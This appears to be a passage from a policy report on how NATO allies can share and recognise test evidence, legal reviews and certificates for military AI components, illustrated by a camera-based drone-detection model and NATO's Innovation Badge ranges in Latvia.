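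A written case also makes it easier for an ally to reuse part of the work. The receiving state has its own radar, so it can replace the radar evidence and keep the camera evidence if the conditions are similar enough. Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it through operation. After a model update, the supplier could mark the evidence from the old version, so the ally would know which parts of the case to distrust until new results arrived.

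A supplier can even hide part of the assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions about using such cases to certify machinery, suggests dividing a case into modules and hiding the contents of some to protect intellectual property. For instance, the supplying state could disclose the claim that its training images cover snow but keep the images secret, and the ally would have to take that module on trust. Even with full disclosure, two auditors may reach different conclusions because, according to the same paper, they lack objective criteria for deciding when a case is acceptable. A British auditor's approval of a case is therefore weaker evidence of what a Polish auditor would decide than it would be for something easily measured, such as the thickness of armour plate.

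### Article 36 and the legal review of weapons

A technically sound system may still be unlawful to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to assess any new weapon, means or method of warfare it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains in *Legal Review of New Weapons* that a state must determine whether using a new weapon, means or method would break international law in some or all circumstances.

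All NATO members except the United States and Turkey are parties to the protocol. So is Australia, which works with Britain and the United States in AUKUS. The United States conducts its own reviews, and *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes how Directive 3000.09 calls for a legal review before fielding. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires states outside the protocol to conduct reviews.

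The treaty prescribes no method, although the ICRC thinks it implies that states must set up internal procedures. Many may not have done so. By 2006 only nine states had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a national review mechanism. That count is 20 years old, but a receiving state still shouldn't assume that an ally's lawyers have reviewed a component.

They may also have decided that they didn't need a review. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, states have to choose which military uses of AI they review. Software that selects targets for an autonomous weapon clearly fits the treaty's categories, while other uses, such as some in intelligence or logistics, are harder to classify. A supplying state that uses the drone model only to alert operators might reasonably treat it as a sensor and skip the review. If its ally then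 connects the model to a gun, the combination needs a review that nobody has done.

A receiving state can use the facts and reasoning in its ally's review, but it can't treat the ally's conclusion as its own. Each party has a separate duty to review the weapons it acquires as well as those it develops. The ICRC explains in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* that a weapon may pass review for one use and fail for another, and that reviewers need only consider its normal or expected use. For example, the supplying state may have expected to use its anti-drone gun at a desert base. If the receiving state's airfield has a village at one end and paragliders overhead, its lawyers would want to know how often the gun's model mistakes a paraglider for a drone, which the supplier may never have measured.

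States still have practical reasons to rely on allies. A small state may have few specialist lawyers and no access to the model's technical records, so its own review could be worse informed than the supplier's. That state can sensibly start from the supplier's review, if it can get it, and concentrate on how its own use and legal obligations differ. Article 36 does not oblige the supplier to share its review, so the receiving state has to ask for it.

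### What to ask for beyond the certificate

A supplier's requirement may leave out false alarms. The US Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical alarm whose developers are rewarded for its ability to detect attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the alarm can produce too many false alarms to be useful. If the drone model had the same fault, a certificate that covers only detection would not reveal it.

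The certified conditions may also be vaguer than they look. "Daylight, fixed camera" could describe a flat range in July or a fjord in January. Britain tells teams buying civilian robots for military use to identify how military conditions differ from those the designers planned for, and to test how far performance drops. A receiving state could do the same with an ally's component. It would list its own cameras, weather, backgrounds and drones before reading the certificate, then compare that list with the certified conditions line by line.

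A single detection rate can also hide large differences between types of target. Suppose the supplier flew 900 quadcopters and 100 fixed-wing drones, and the model found 882 of the quadcopters (98%) but only 68 of the fixed-wing drones (68%). The certificate would give the overall rate, 950 of 1,000, or 95%. If half the drones that threaten the receiving state are fixed-wing and the rest are quadcopters, the state should expect the model to find about 83%, even if all other conditions match the test. The state can calculate this itself if the supplier provides a rate for each type. It also needs the number of trials for each type, because rates from small samples are uncertain.

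Suppliers have good reason to leave out known failures, because an enemy could use the list to evade the model. Britain also requires a model to be classified at least as highly as any secret data used to develop it, which could restrict who sees the details. A supplier might compromise by telling its ally that the model performs badly in low sun, without giving the exact angles and paint colours that defeat it. The ally could then rely more on radar at dawn.

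A certificate may not show how independent the testers were. A developer that tests its own model knows it best but has an obvious stake in a good result. A separate government team has less of a stake, though it may still rely on the developer's data. The receiving state should ask who chose the test conditions, who held the data and who could have stopped the release.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office

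In operational tests, regular troops try a system under realistic conditions. In the United States the armed services run these tests, and a Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees them. The office reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, which created it in 1983. In a letter to Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Warren and other members of the armed services committees trace the office's origin to scandals that included test failures of the Sergeant York air defence gun.

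On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he put the savings at $300 million a year.

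Sources differ on how many people worked at the office before the cut. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists authorised civilian posts by unit. They total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 staff before the cut, 82 of them civilians, which would fit GAO's table if a few posts were vacant. The letter to Hegseth cites a GAO briefing that put the starting figure higher, at 126 civilian posts. By GAO's table, the number of posts grew by half between June and January, but was still only about half what it had been in May. The unit for land warfare, which would probably oversee tests of a ground-based anti-drone gun, went from 19 posts to 5.

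The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), citing GAO's findings, reports that some of the remaining staff still took on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. The order also ended contractor support, and for about two months staff struggled to oversee programmes because they lacked access to the contractor's central store of test data. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

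The department's case has some support. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect safety, since the services still test their own weapons. But an ally has particular reason to want that second opinion, because it can't easily tell how rigorous a service's own tests were. The department has also been slow to show that the cuts did no harm. Congress asked for a report on their effects within 60 days of passing its 2026 spending law, and the office had not delivered it by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

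A favourable finding from the office is still useful, but an ally should check its date and whether the person responsible knew that kind of weapon. More often, there may be no finding at all. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, which a new anti-drone system could plausibly take. The office used to publish unclassified annual reports on major weapons on its website, but Senator Warren's office found that all of them had disappeared by 31 July 2026. An ally that wants to know what the office concluded about a component now has to ask Washington for the report.

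## Choosing an agreement for exchanging test evidence

The drone model's certificate leaves out some things the receiving state wants to know, such as the detection rate for each type of drone. To get this information, the receiving state needs an agreement with the supplying state. Before negotiating one, it has to decide how much of its ally's work to use in place of its own.

### Four degrees of recognition

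The most cautious choice is to share information only. The two states tell each other how they test and which conditions cause problems, but each runs its own trials. If the supplier reports that its model misses drones in low sun, the receiving state can schedule flights at dawn rather than rely on luck to find the problem. This saves planning time but not much money. The risk is small, although testers may look for problems only where their ally has already looked. Sharing information suits states that have just started working together, or whose cameras and airfields differ so much that the supplier's results would be of little use to the receiver.

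A state that accepts raw test data uses the supplier's records of individual trials and does its own analysis. Suppose the supplier flew 1,000 quadcopters and the model detected 950, counting an alert at any point in the flight as a detection. The receiving state needs the alert before the drone comes within 400 metres, so that the operator has time to react. If the records give the distance at each alert, its analysts can recount and might find that only 880 flights qualify. This saves them months of testing on a range, but they still depend on the supplier to have measured the distances correctly and included every failed flight. Raw data suits a state that has good analysts and whose conditions overlap with the supplier's.

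Accepting findings means adopting the supplier's conclusion, here that the model detects 95% of quadcopters by day. The receiving state doesn't have to repeat the test flights or the analysis, but it also adopts the supplier's definition of a detection and would never learn about the 70 late alerts. Accepting findings makes sense when both test teams follow the same written procedure and know each other's work, or when a mistake would have minor consequences.

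Finally, a state can accept the certificate itself without assessing anything. The component could then enter service within days, but the receiving state also accepts the supplier's requirement, its tolerance for risk and its assumptions about where the model will work. This option suits requirements that are the same everywhere, such as the electrical safety of the camera housing, provided the receiving state has some reason to trust the authority that signed the certificate. Accepting a certificate can't replace the state's own legal review of a weapon.

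A supplier will tend to offer a certificate, while the receiving state will often want the raw test data. A state that accepts a certificate has to take the most on trust and learns the least about the model. Raw data requires less trust but shows exactly when the model fails, and Stanley-Lockman warns that allies may hesitate to share test data because it could reveal their systems' vulnerabilities. As a compromise, the supplier can provide the certificate for electrical safety, its own findings on cybersecurity, and raw data on detection.

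### The American test programme

The United States has a standing system for some of these exchanges, the International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP). According to the fiscal 2024 edition of *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), allies used to buy American test services mostly through foreign military sales, the channel for buying American weapons. Congress created an alternative in 2001, which DOT&E has run since 2003.

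The U.S. Code (2010) allows the Pentagon to sign agreements under which each side can test defence equipment at the other's facilities and pays the direct costs of its own tests. FindLaw's *Cooperative agreements for reciprocal use of test facilities* reproduces the definition of a test facility, which covers any range or other facility where such testing can happen. That seems broad enough to include a secure computer room where testers run a drone's AI model on recorded video.

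A memorandum between two or more defence ministries sets the general conditions and can last for decades. The Dutch one dates from 2004, and the two countries extended it by ten years in fiscal 2024. The states then sign a project arrangement under the memorandum for each piece of work. It may let one state use the other's range, set up a joint test, transfer test equipment, or create a working group to exchange information. When the states want more tests of the same kind, they add an annex.

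The United States had 12 bilateral and two multilateral memorandums in fiscal 2024, with 33 projects in effect. One multilateral memorandum links it with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The other, as DOT&E described it in 2023, links it with France, Germany, Italy and Britain. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the same number of memorandums a year later and 34 projects. Of the 17 documents the director signed that year, 11 were annexes or amendments to older projects, four began new projects, and two were annexes to those new projects.

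### Sky Sabre at White Sands

In 2021 Britain took Sky Sabre, the British Army's ground-based air defence system, to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to test it before declaring it ready for initial use. The project arrangement let Britain use US Army staff as well as the range. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2022 edition, Britain received data on how the system detected threats, decided which was most urgent, allocated a weapon and engaged the target. American staff also helped analyse what happened after each launch.

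Data on each stage are much more useful than a count of hits. If Sky Sabre had let a target through, the British could have checked whether the radar missed it, the software ranked it too low, or the system chose the wrong launcher. A state testing the drone model should ask for the same breakdown, because the camera, the model, the data link or the operator might have caused a missed drone.

At White Sands, the Americans supplied a place to test a British-owned system and records of the results. Britain drew its own conclusions, without anyone recognising a certificate. A receiving state could use a similar arrangement to test an ally's component, for example by bringing its own cameras to the supplier's range and connecting the sealed drone model to them.

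Britain relied on foreign ranges to test Sky Sabre for years. *Land Ceptor*, by the British defence ministry's equipment organisation, DE&S, reports that the first successful firing trials of the system's missile took place on a Swedish range near the Baltic. DE&S also describes the first live firing in Britain, which came later, during a NATO exercise in the Outer Hebrides. Testing abroad was reasonable for a missile, which flies much the same way over New Mexico as over Scotland once engineers allow for differences in the air. But a test in the New Mexico desert would be poor evidence of whether a camera model can tell a drone from a gull in Scotland.

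### Does any arrangement cover AI?

None of the 34 projects in DOT&E's latest list has AI in its title or description. Many concern chemical and biological defence, electronic warfare, or aircraft and their weapons. One let Germany test an assault rifle in desert, cold and tropical conditions.

Three projects come close, all on robotic or autonomous vehicles. Germany and the United States have had a working group on test instruments for such vehicles since 2018. Under a separate arrangement, which was due to end in October 2026, the US Army transfers instruments and software to the German military so that it can standardise its test procedures and data analysis. The US Army also exchanges procedures with Italy for testing how unmanned vehicles manoeuvre and how armed autonomous ones perform. All three projects mainly concern test methods, so they count as information sharing, the most cautious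 degree of recognition.

An AI arrangement could exist without the public knowing about it. GAO's *International Agreements* (2026) explains that when an arrangement for using test facilities is non-binding, the Pentagon typically does not have to report it to anyone outside the department. The exception is AUKUS, the partnership with Australia and Britain that has run its own AI trials. DOT&E's annual reports have also become harder to consult since the office removed its links to them, though the watchdog group POGO hosts copies.

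Some agreements outside the test programme do name AI. In June 2019 the Pentagon's AI centre agreed to work with Singapore's defence technology agency on AI for disaster relief, which Stanley-Lockman describes as a relatively uncontroversial place to start. That agreement covers collaboration on technology but doesn't oblige either side to accept the other's tests.

An ally may not need an AI-specific agreement to exchange test evidence, because the test programme has covered software for years. In 2021 Canada used the programme to test upgraded software for its CF-18 fighters at China Lake in California. The testers checked whether the aircraft could intercept radar signals, identify where they came from, rank them and defend itself. A drone recogniser performs a similar kind of task on video. A more likely obstacle is that no two states have yet agreed what test records for a learned model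 should contain.

### How long the paperwork takes

An ally that already has a memorandum with the United States is much better placed to exchange test evidence than one that doesn't. In 2021 Stanley-Lockman considered the absence of Japan, South Korea and India the most obvious weakness of the American test agreements. Japan signed a memorandum in March 2024 that lasts until 2049.

Even with a memorandum, a new project can be slow to start. GAO found that top-level Pentagon review of acquisition-related arrangements, including those for test facilities, typically takes 3 to 15 months, although the department's goal is generally 90 days or less. From January 2025, officials also paused some arrangements for at least six months to check that they fitted the new administration's priorities. The armed services set up or amended 73 arrangements in fiscal 2022 and 58 in fiscal 2025, a drop that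 officials blamed on staff shortages and the slow reviews.

Amendments are a particular problem for AI. The Pentagon now wants six months' notice of a substantive amendment, such as a change in scope, up from 60 days. If a project arrangement names one version of a drone-recognition model and the supplier retrains it every two months, the model will have changed three times by the end of the notice period. The states would do better to define the scope as the model and its successors, and to record version numbers in the test reports.

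As a receiving state, the United States can avoid needing an international agreement. The U.S. Department of Defense's *FCT 101 Brief* (2025) explains that under the Foreign Comparative Testing programme, American testers contract directly with a foreign company and buy only as many items as they need for the test. A smaller state could sign a similar contract with a company that sells drone models, but it would get only its own test results and no right to see the supplying government's.

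### Airworthiness: checking the authority first

Military aviation has gone furthest in letting one state use another's approvals. In 2008, European defence ministries set up a forum of their airworthiness authorities under the European Defence Agency, and the forum wrote a common process for authorities to recognise each other. One authority completes a long standard questionnaire about its legal powers, independence, staff and rules. Another reviews the answers, visits if it wants to, and records which parts of the first authority's work it will rely on and with what limits.

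So recognition applies to the authority, and the decision about each aircraft comes afterwards. When a recognised authority has certified a transport plane, a second state can reuse the tests and analysis behind the certificate and concentrate on what differs in its own version, such as a national radio or a new role. This is much closer to accepting the authority's findings than to accepting its certificate without reading the evidence.

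The process works partly because the authorities already use similar technical requirements and all want to prevent aircraft crashes, which are hard to hide. A drone model, by contrast, can miss targets for months without anyone noticing. Still, the order of work would suit AI well. A receiving state could ask an ally's AI test organisation whether it holds its own test data, whether it can stop a release, and how it found the last serious fault. The answers would apply to every component that organisation tests, so asking these questions would save work overall after the second or third component.

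### STANAG 4107: an ally's inspector in the factory

NATO's standardisation agreement 4107 deals with the narrower problem of checking a foreign supplier's work. If a Dutch ministry buys equipment from a company in Italy, it can ask the Italian government's quality assurance service to inspect the work, usually without charge, instead of sending its own inspectors. The Netherlands does the same for Italy when Italy buys from a Dutch company. The request explains which risks worry the buyer, and the inspector concentrates on those.

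Trust is easier here because the inspector checks only whether the company is meeting the quality requirements in the contract. The company remains responsible for the product, and the buyer still decides whether the product is what it needs.

This kind of inspection could be useful when the receiving state can't see a component's training data. An Italian inspector might be allowed into a room that a Dutch inspector can't enter. For the drone model, the inspector could confirm that the developers kept the test images out of the training set, that they recorded corrections to the labels, and that the file they shipped is the file they tested. The receiving state would get a signed report without seeing the imagery.

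The inspector can only check what the contract requires, however, so the receiving state has to write those requirements in beforehand. There may be no contract if a government developed the model and is lending it to an ally. An inspector who has spent a career checking welds and wiring also may not know how test images leak into training data. The United States has separate quality assurance memorandums with some countries, including South Korea, and Stanley-Lockman suggests using them for AI while there are no technical standards to certify against.

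### The Common Criteria and the limit on recognition

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smartcards. An approved laboratory evaluates the product and a national body certifies the result. Around 30 countries have agreed to recognise the certificates, so a company that has its firewall evaluated in Germany need not repeat the evaluation in Canada. Experts from other participating countries periodically check each national body that issues certificates.

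The standard has seven assurance levels, which measure how deeply the evaluators examined the product. At level 2, they study the design in outline, test the product and look for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. From level 4, they also examine at least part of the source code. A higher level means there is more evidence that the product's security features work, not that it has more of them.

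Members originally had to recognise certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2. They kept the limit at level 4 only for types of product where an international group of experts has written a common profile, which sets out the security requirements and the tests to perform. A country can still issue a certificate at level 5 or 6, but other members need not recognise anything above the limit.

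The members wanted results that laboratories in different countries could reproduce, which is difficult at the higher levels because they depend more on the evaluators' judgement and on access to the design. Five governments had signed the first version of the arrangement in 1998. Sixteen years later, the members cut back what they had promised to recognise, even though they had far more shared experience than any states now have with military AI.

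For smartcards, by contrast, a group of European countries recognised each other's certificates at the highest levels, because their laboratories had worked out together how to attack a smartcard and how to score the difficulty of each attack. This suggests starting with one kind of component for AI. A few states could agree how to test a model that detects small drones from a fixed camera, including the distances, the backgrounds and what counts as a detection, and then recognise each other's findings for that kind of model only. NATO's Innovation Badge, which rewards products tested by agreed procedures, is a step in this direction.

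### Can these tools be reused for AI?

Stanley-Lockman argued in a 2021 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the Pentagon already had test agreements, procurement agreements and quality assurance memorandums with its allies, and could apply them to AI without lengthy new negotiations. Other experts had called for new international test beds. Stanley-Lockman thought those might be the best technical choice but would stall over budgets and political coordination, whereas allies could start paying to use each other's existing facilities much sooner. The US National Security Commission on AI also proposed using an existing body, NATO's conference of national armaments directors, to pursue cooperation on AI and its standards.

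The paper also points to a less familiar tool, the annexes that some American procurement agreements allow. An annex lists exactly which technical data two states may exchange, so the states can leave out whatever is too sensitive. A 1970 annex with Israel covered software development methods and the testing of new technologies. An annex for the drone model could include the log of each test flight and exclude the video. Even with an annex, the company may hold the rights to the data.

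The main objection to these tools is that they all assume a fixed design, while developers often retrain AI models. An airworthiness certificate covers a type of aircraft, a quality inspector compares a product with an agreed specification, and a Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product. Stanley-Lockman partly concedes this, noting that existing certifications will not necessarily account for new behaviour in systems that continue to learn.

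An AI model is usually fixed between updates, and every copy is identical, unlike aircraft of the same type. States can therefore exchange evidence about version 7 of a drone's AI model as they would about a type of aircraft. They then have to repeat the exchange for version 8, so this approach depends on whether they can work fast enough to keep up with the updates.

Test agreements can cover repeated testing. Stanley-Lockman notes that the American template for using an ally's facilities has an option for several test periods over several years. DOT&E's list also includes a joint project with Australia and Britain, running from 2023 to 2033, for continued testing of the F-35 fighter. The project is meant to avoid duplicate tests and give the partners test reports while the aircraft's software keeps changing.

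Defenders of reuse can also cite the older schemes' rules for changes, though this argument is less convincing for learned models. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't repeat every test after redesigning a door latch, because engineers can show that the latch has no effect on the engines. Common Criteria bodies similarly let a vendor update a certified product without a new evaluation if the change has little effect on security. Retraining a learned model, however, can alter every weight at once, and the weights don't show which behaviour has changed.

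The states could instead classify updates by their measured effect on performance. They might agree on a library of test clips that the developers never see and run each new version on it. If performance does not drop meaningfully for any type of drone or weather, the earlier evidence remains valid and the receiving state repeats only a few live flights. If detection of fixed-wing drones falls from 90% to 80%, the update counts as a major change and the full trials start again. The library would miss failures in conditions that nobody had filmed, so the live flights remain necessary.

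Another option is to recognise the supplier's process for making updates, much as a quality inspector does under STANAG 4107. The receiving state would accept a new version only if the supplier had followed the agreed steps and sent the results. This can keep up with frequent software updates, but checking the process doesn't guarantee a good model, so the receiving state also needs the test clips. Neither method would help much with a model that keeps learning after delivery, so a state that wants to rely on exchanged evidence should ask the supplier to switch that learning off.

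These replies deal with changes to the model but not changes of place, and even a frozen model can fail when it moves from a dry range to a wet airfield. So the parts of the old schemes most worth reusing now are the practical ones, such as the rules on payment, secrecy and access to ranges. To recognise an ally's AI certificate outright, states would need a common requirement and a tested authority, and they have neither for most military AI.

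For the drone model, the receiving state should ask for raw test data under an existing memorandum. The request should cover later versions of the model, with a new set of records for each. If there is a contract with the developer, the receiving state should also ask the supplying state's quality inspectors to check how the developer handled the training and test images. It should get written permission to show the evidence to any third ally that shares its air defence network, because that ally will soon ask the same questions.

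## Testing at shared NATO ranges: the Innovation Badge

An agreement between two states provides test evidence only to those two. A third ally that wants the drone model has to negotiate its own access or ask permission to see their evidence. NATO is building an alternative in which a company brings its product to a shared range, testers follow a procedure the allies have agreed on, and any member can use the result. The ranges are open and companies have flown drones at them, but the NATO Innovation Badge, the quality mark that the tests are meant to lead to, is less developed.

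### Two years from need to use

The scheme comes from the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which NATO's leaders endorsed in The Hague on 25 June 2025. The plan sets a limit of 24 months between identifying a need and bringing a new product into allied forces (NATO, 2025). Within that period, allies aim to spend about three months on market research and to finish testing and integration within 12 months of finding a candidate. The 24-month and 12-month limits apply only "in general", and immature technology may take longer. Military procurement has traditionally taken closer to a decade, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO has a counter drone problem*.

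Allies also agreed to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks" in return for speed. Skipping a test is arguably a procedural risk, though the troops who use the product would bear the consequences.

The plan created the badges and the innovation ranges, which are standing facilities for testing new products in realistic conditions. It does much less on certification, where allies will try to speed up the "cross-recognition of certification standards" on a voluntary basis. If Dutch and Norwegian authorities recognised each other's standard for drone detectors, for example, a supplier could prepare one set of evidence for both. The plan leaves implementation to the allies because they develop almost all military capabilities nationally.

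Under the 2025 plan, a product could also earn a badge through tests at national centres, in military exercises, or at the test centres of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups. DIANA took 150 companies into its 2026 programme, and in May it announced the first five to receive further help towards military use (NATO DIANA 2026). By then, NATO officials were describing the badge as a mark for systems tested at the ranges. A DIANA centre with the right staff might still be a better place than a range to test a drone recogniser by itself on recorded video.

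### Five ranges in six countries

Six countries lead the five ranges. Latvia, Estonia, Italy and the Netherlands lead one each, and Finland and Sweden lead one together. NATO's announcement, which ASDNews (2026) reproduced, lists five ranges, and Tarja Jaakkola, speaking for NATO at a drone summit in Riga, gave the same number in UK Defence Journal's *NATO accelerates counter drone testing and capacity*. The news site UK Defence Journal itself gives the total as six because it counts Finland and Sweden separately.

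The relevant range for the drone model is Sēlija, a military training area in Latvia about 100 kilometres southeast of Riga. It is the only shared range that specialises in drones and counter-drone systems. Estonia's range tests cyber products, the joint Finnish-Swedish range tests communications, Italy's is for underwater testing, and the Dutch range covers shallow seas.

### How a product would earn a badge

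NATO officials explained the procedure to journalists in May 2026, before they had finished it. For counter-drone systems it would work like this:

1. NATO defines use cases. By May it had nine: protecting a point, an area or a border, each with a fixed, a transportable and a moving system.
2. NATO and its members agree on how to test. Officials started from a European civilian standard for counter-drone equipment and worked with Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia to adapt it. They wanted something looser than a full standard, so that they could revise it as drones change.
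3. A company brings one configuration of its product to a range. The host nation decides which companies take part in each campaign.
4. The range runs the tests while observers from the other ranges watch, to keep the method the same everywhere.
5. The product receives a score from one to ten for each use case, with no overall pass or fail.

A system might score eight for guarding a fixed site and three for protecting a convoy, and an ally that only needs to guard an airfield could ignore the lower score. The observers are a sensible safeguard, but limited for now. An Italian observer can see whether the Latvian testers followed the procedure, but may have more expertise in sonar than in quadcopters, and no second range specialises in the same tests, so there are no equivalent results for comparison.

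A senior NATO official told UK Defence Journal that the badge is an "assurance level by a trusted party" and "not a certification". Officials compare it to the Common Criteria for IT security, in which governments have promised to recognise each other's certificates up to a limit. No ally has made such a promise about badges, so a product with a badge would still need whatever certificates national law requires. In July 2026 NATO leaders promised to help small suppliers with "certification and accreditation pathways", which suggests that a badge alone is not enough.

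### Hits and misses at Sēlija

Latvia planned five campaigns at Sēlija for 2026, in March, May, July, September and November. In the first, from 9 to 13 March, 17 companies, four of them Ukrainian, tested drones and counter-drone systems. Army Recognition's *NATO Launches First Counter-Drone Test Campaign in Latvia* reports that the trials focused on performance, speed of response and interoperability. No scores from the trials are public.

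More is known about demonstrations at the range on 26 May, the week of the second campaign. *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes several small companies sending interceptor drones after target drones while officers watched. The first attempt by Eraser, a Latvian company, failed, but a later one succeeded. The Kreuger 100, from Nordic Air Defense, hit its target on the first and third attempts and missed on the second. Blaze, made by Latvia's Origin Robotics, found and destroyed its target. Light rain reduced visibility across the range.

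Two hits in three attempts are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%. It is also hard to determine the cause of a single miss, which could be the radar, the guidance software, the motor or the wind.

Blaze most closely resembles the drone model in the running example. Radar detects the target, computer-vision software follows it as Blaze closes in, and an operator decides whether to set off the warhead. Its success is encouraging, but the vision software only had to follow something that the radar had already found, whereas the drone model has to detect a quadcopter among the gulls by itself.

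No results from the July, September or November badge campaigns appear to be public. In October, NATO's transformation command ran a separate programme, a two-week series of experiments at Sēlija and another Latvian base that included counter-drone systems. Cazalet (2026) explains in *Destroying 9 million drones a year* that the experiments were meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons into a single chain and to give companies time on a range.

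### A marketplace that opened without badges

Officials expected to award the first pilot badges in September 2026, once members had settled the rules over the summer. By early December there was no public report of an award. NATO may have awarded some without announcing it, but that would make the badges of little use to buyers.

The counter-drone marketplace, which officials had described as a place for badged products, opened anyway. On 5 November NATO (2026) announced a catalogue that allies can order from without running their own tender. The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026) lists 16 systems from five companies: Alta Ares, Axon, Northrop Grumman, OSL UK and Quantum Systems. The catalogue's contracts run for 18 months, and NATO plans to hold regular competitions to add newer products.

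Systems almost certainly did not need a badge to enter. In Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter drone vendor pool for nations* (2026), Claudio Palestini, who leads NATO's work on adopting new technology, described standardised testing as a step that would follow selection. The winning systems did have to be in use already in allied countries and Ukraine. NATO has also set aside €3.1 million for members and commands to test the selected systems further, or about €190,000 per system.

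That is hard to reconcile with NATO's promise in July that the marketplace would offer "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible" systems. Cazalet (2026), in *Procurement in one day*, describes the systems as tested and verified for particular uses. According to Shephard's *Can NATO's CUAS marketplace turn urgent demand into deliveries?*, a NATO agency "evaluated and selected" them. Neither account establishes that NATO flew drones against all 16 systems under one procedure. Use in war is good evidence that a product is worth having, but it seldom produces a reliable miss rate, because nobody knows how many drones went undetected.

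It is also hard to know which of the 16 systems contain AI, since NATO named the companies but not the products. The clearest case is Alta Ares, a French company founded in 2024. One of its products, Pixel Lock, steers an interceptor in its last seconds of flight, and another, CYCLOPS, picks the threat and the response. Nexithon Technologies' *A 2024 Startup Took Six of NATO's Sixteen Counter-Drone Lots* (2026) reports the company's account that it trained its software on operational data from Ukraine and the Gulf. The data came from encounters with large attack drones and loitering munitions, which fly and look quite different from a quadcopter at the edge of an airfield.

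For the other companies, Cazalet expects software that combines data from several sensors and automates some tasks. This software could use trained models or ordinary programming. An ally that orders from the catalogue should ask the company which parts of the system are trained models, what data it trained them on, and what happens when it retrains them.

### A good product can hide a mediocre model

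Suppose the drone model is eventually tested at Sēlija as part of a complete product, with a radar and an interceptor, and the product earns an eight for area protection. The marketplace's version of that use case covers sites up to three kilometres across, including airbases, so it resembles what the receiving state needs. The state would know that someone other than the seller had tested the product, and it could compare the eight with a competitor's six. A badge would make it much easier to draw up a shortlist than it is now, when buyers often have to compare sales demonstrations or national tests done under different conditions.

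The product's score would be much weaker evidence about the model inside it. Imagine that testers fly 100 drones at the site. The radar detects 90 of them, and the model detects 60, including five that the radar missed. Together they detect 95, and the product scores well. But the receiving state wants only the model, to support an older radar that would have detected 70 of the same drones. Depending on how much their detections overlap, the old radar and the model together could detect anywhere from 70 to 100. The figure of 95, let alone a score of eight, doesn't narrow this range. The state would need the model's own detections for each flight.

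The opposite mistake is possible too. An excellent model could sit in a product that scores badly because its interceptor is slow.

Range staff could avoid both problems at little extra cost by saving the model's output during each flight, with the time of every detection, because the drones are already flying. The supplier would have to allow it, and NATO would have to decide which allies could see the records. Without these records, a single score could also combine detections and false alarms in a way that doesn't fit any particular user's needs. NATO has not published how its testers would turn measurements into a score from one to ten.

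A score also reflects conditions at the Sēlija demonstration area, a two-kilometre square of grass and sand surrounded by pine forest. It would be useful to Estonia or Finland, but a state with an airfield on a sea cliff would still have to find out how the model handles seabirds. The badge is also for products that companies want to sell. If the supplying state's own engineers built the model and the government is lending it to an ally, there may be no company to enter it.

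### When does an update cancel the badge?

A badge would apply to the configuration that the company brought to the range. The company would have to test again after a significant change, but the existing badge might cover a minor update. In May, members were still negotiating which changes count as significant and how often companies should return to a range. No agreed rule has become public since.

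A rule based on how much of the product has changed would probably let a retrained model through, because the camera, computer and file size all stay the same.

The problem is worse because there are only five campaigns a year, or roughly one every two months. If a supplier retrains its model monthly, at least half of the versions would never be tested at the range. NATO would like to hold a campaign about every six weeks. Palestini has said that drone tactics in Ukraine changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, tactics would still change two or three times between six-weekly campaigns.

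Between campaigns, range staff could run each retrained model on a library of unseen test clips, like the one two states might agree on themselves, and suspend the badge if detection clearly dropped. Sēlija is well placed to collect such footage because many kinds of drone fly there in all seasons. Retesting models this way would be fairer to small companies than sending them back to Latvia after every update, and safer than letting them decide which updates are minor.

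### A loose connection to the six principles

Allies promised in the action plan to adopt new products in accordance with the Principles of Responsible Use, as part of a single sentence that also covers international law and NATO's values. The passages on badges do not mention the principles, and the officials who described the scoring did not publicly connect it to them.

Range tests still provide direct evidence of reliability, and they could also cover governability, for example by ordering Blaze's operator to call off an attack at the last moment and checking whether the interceptor breaks off in time. They can't cover traceability or bias in the training data, which the DARB's planned process standard would partly address. A receiving state would ideally want a supplier with both the badge and a certificate under that standard.

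### Speed against a binding standard

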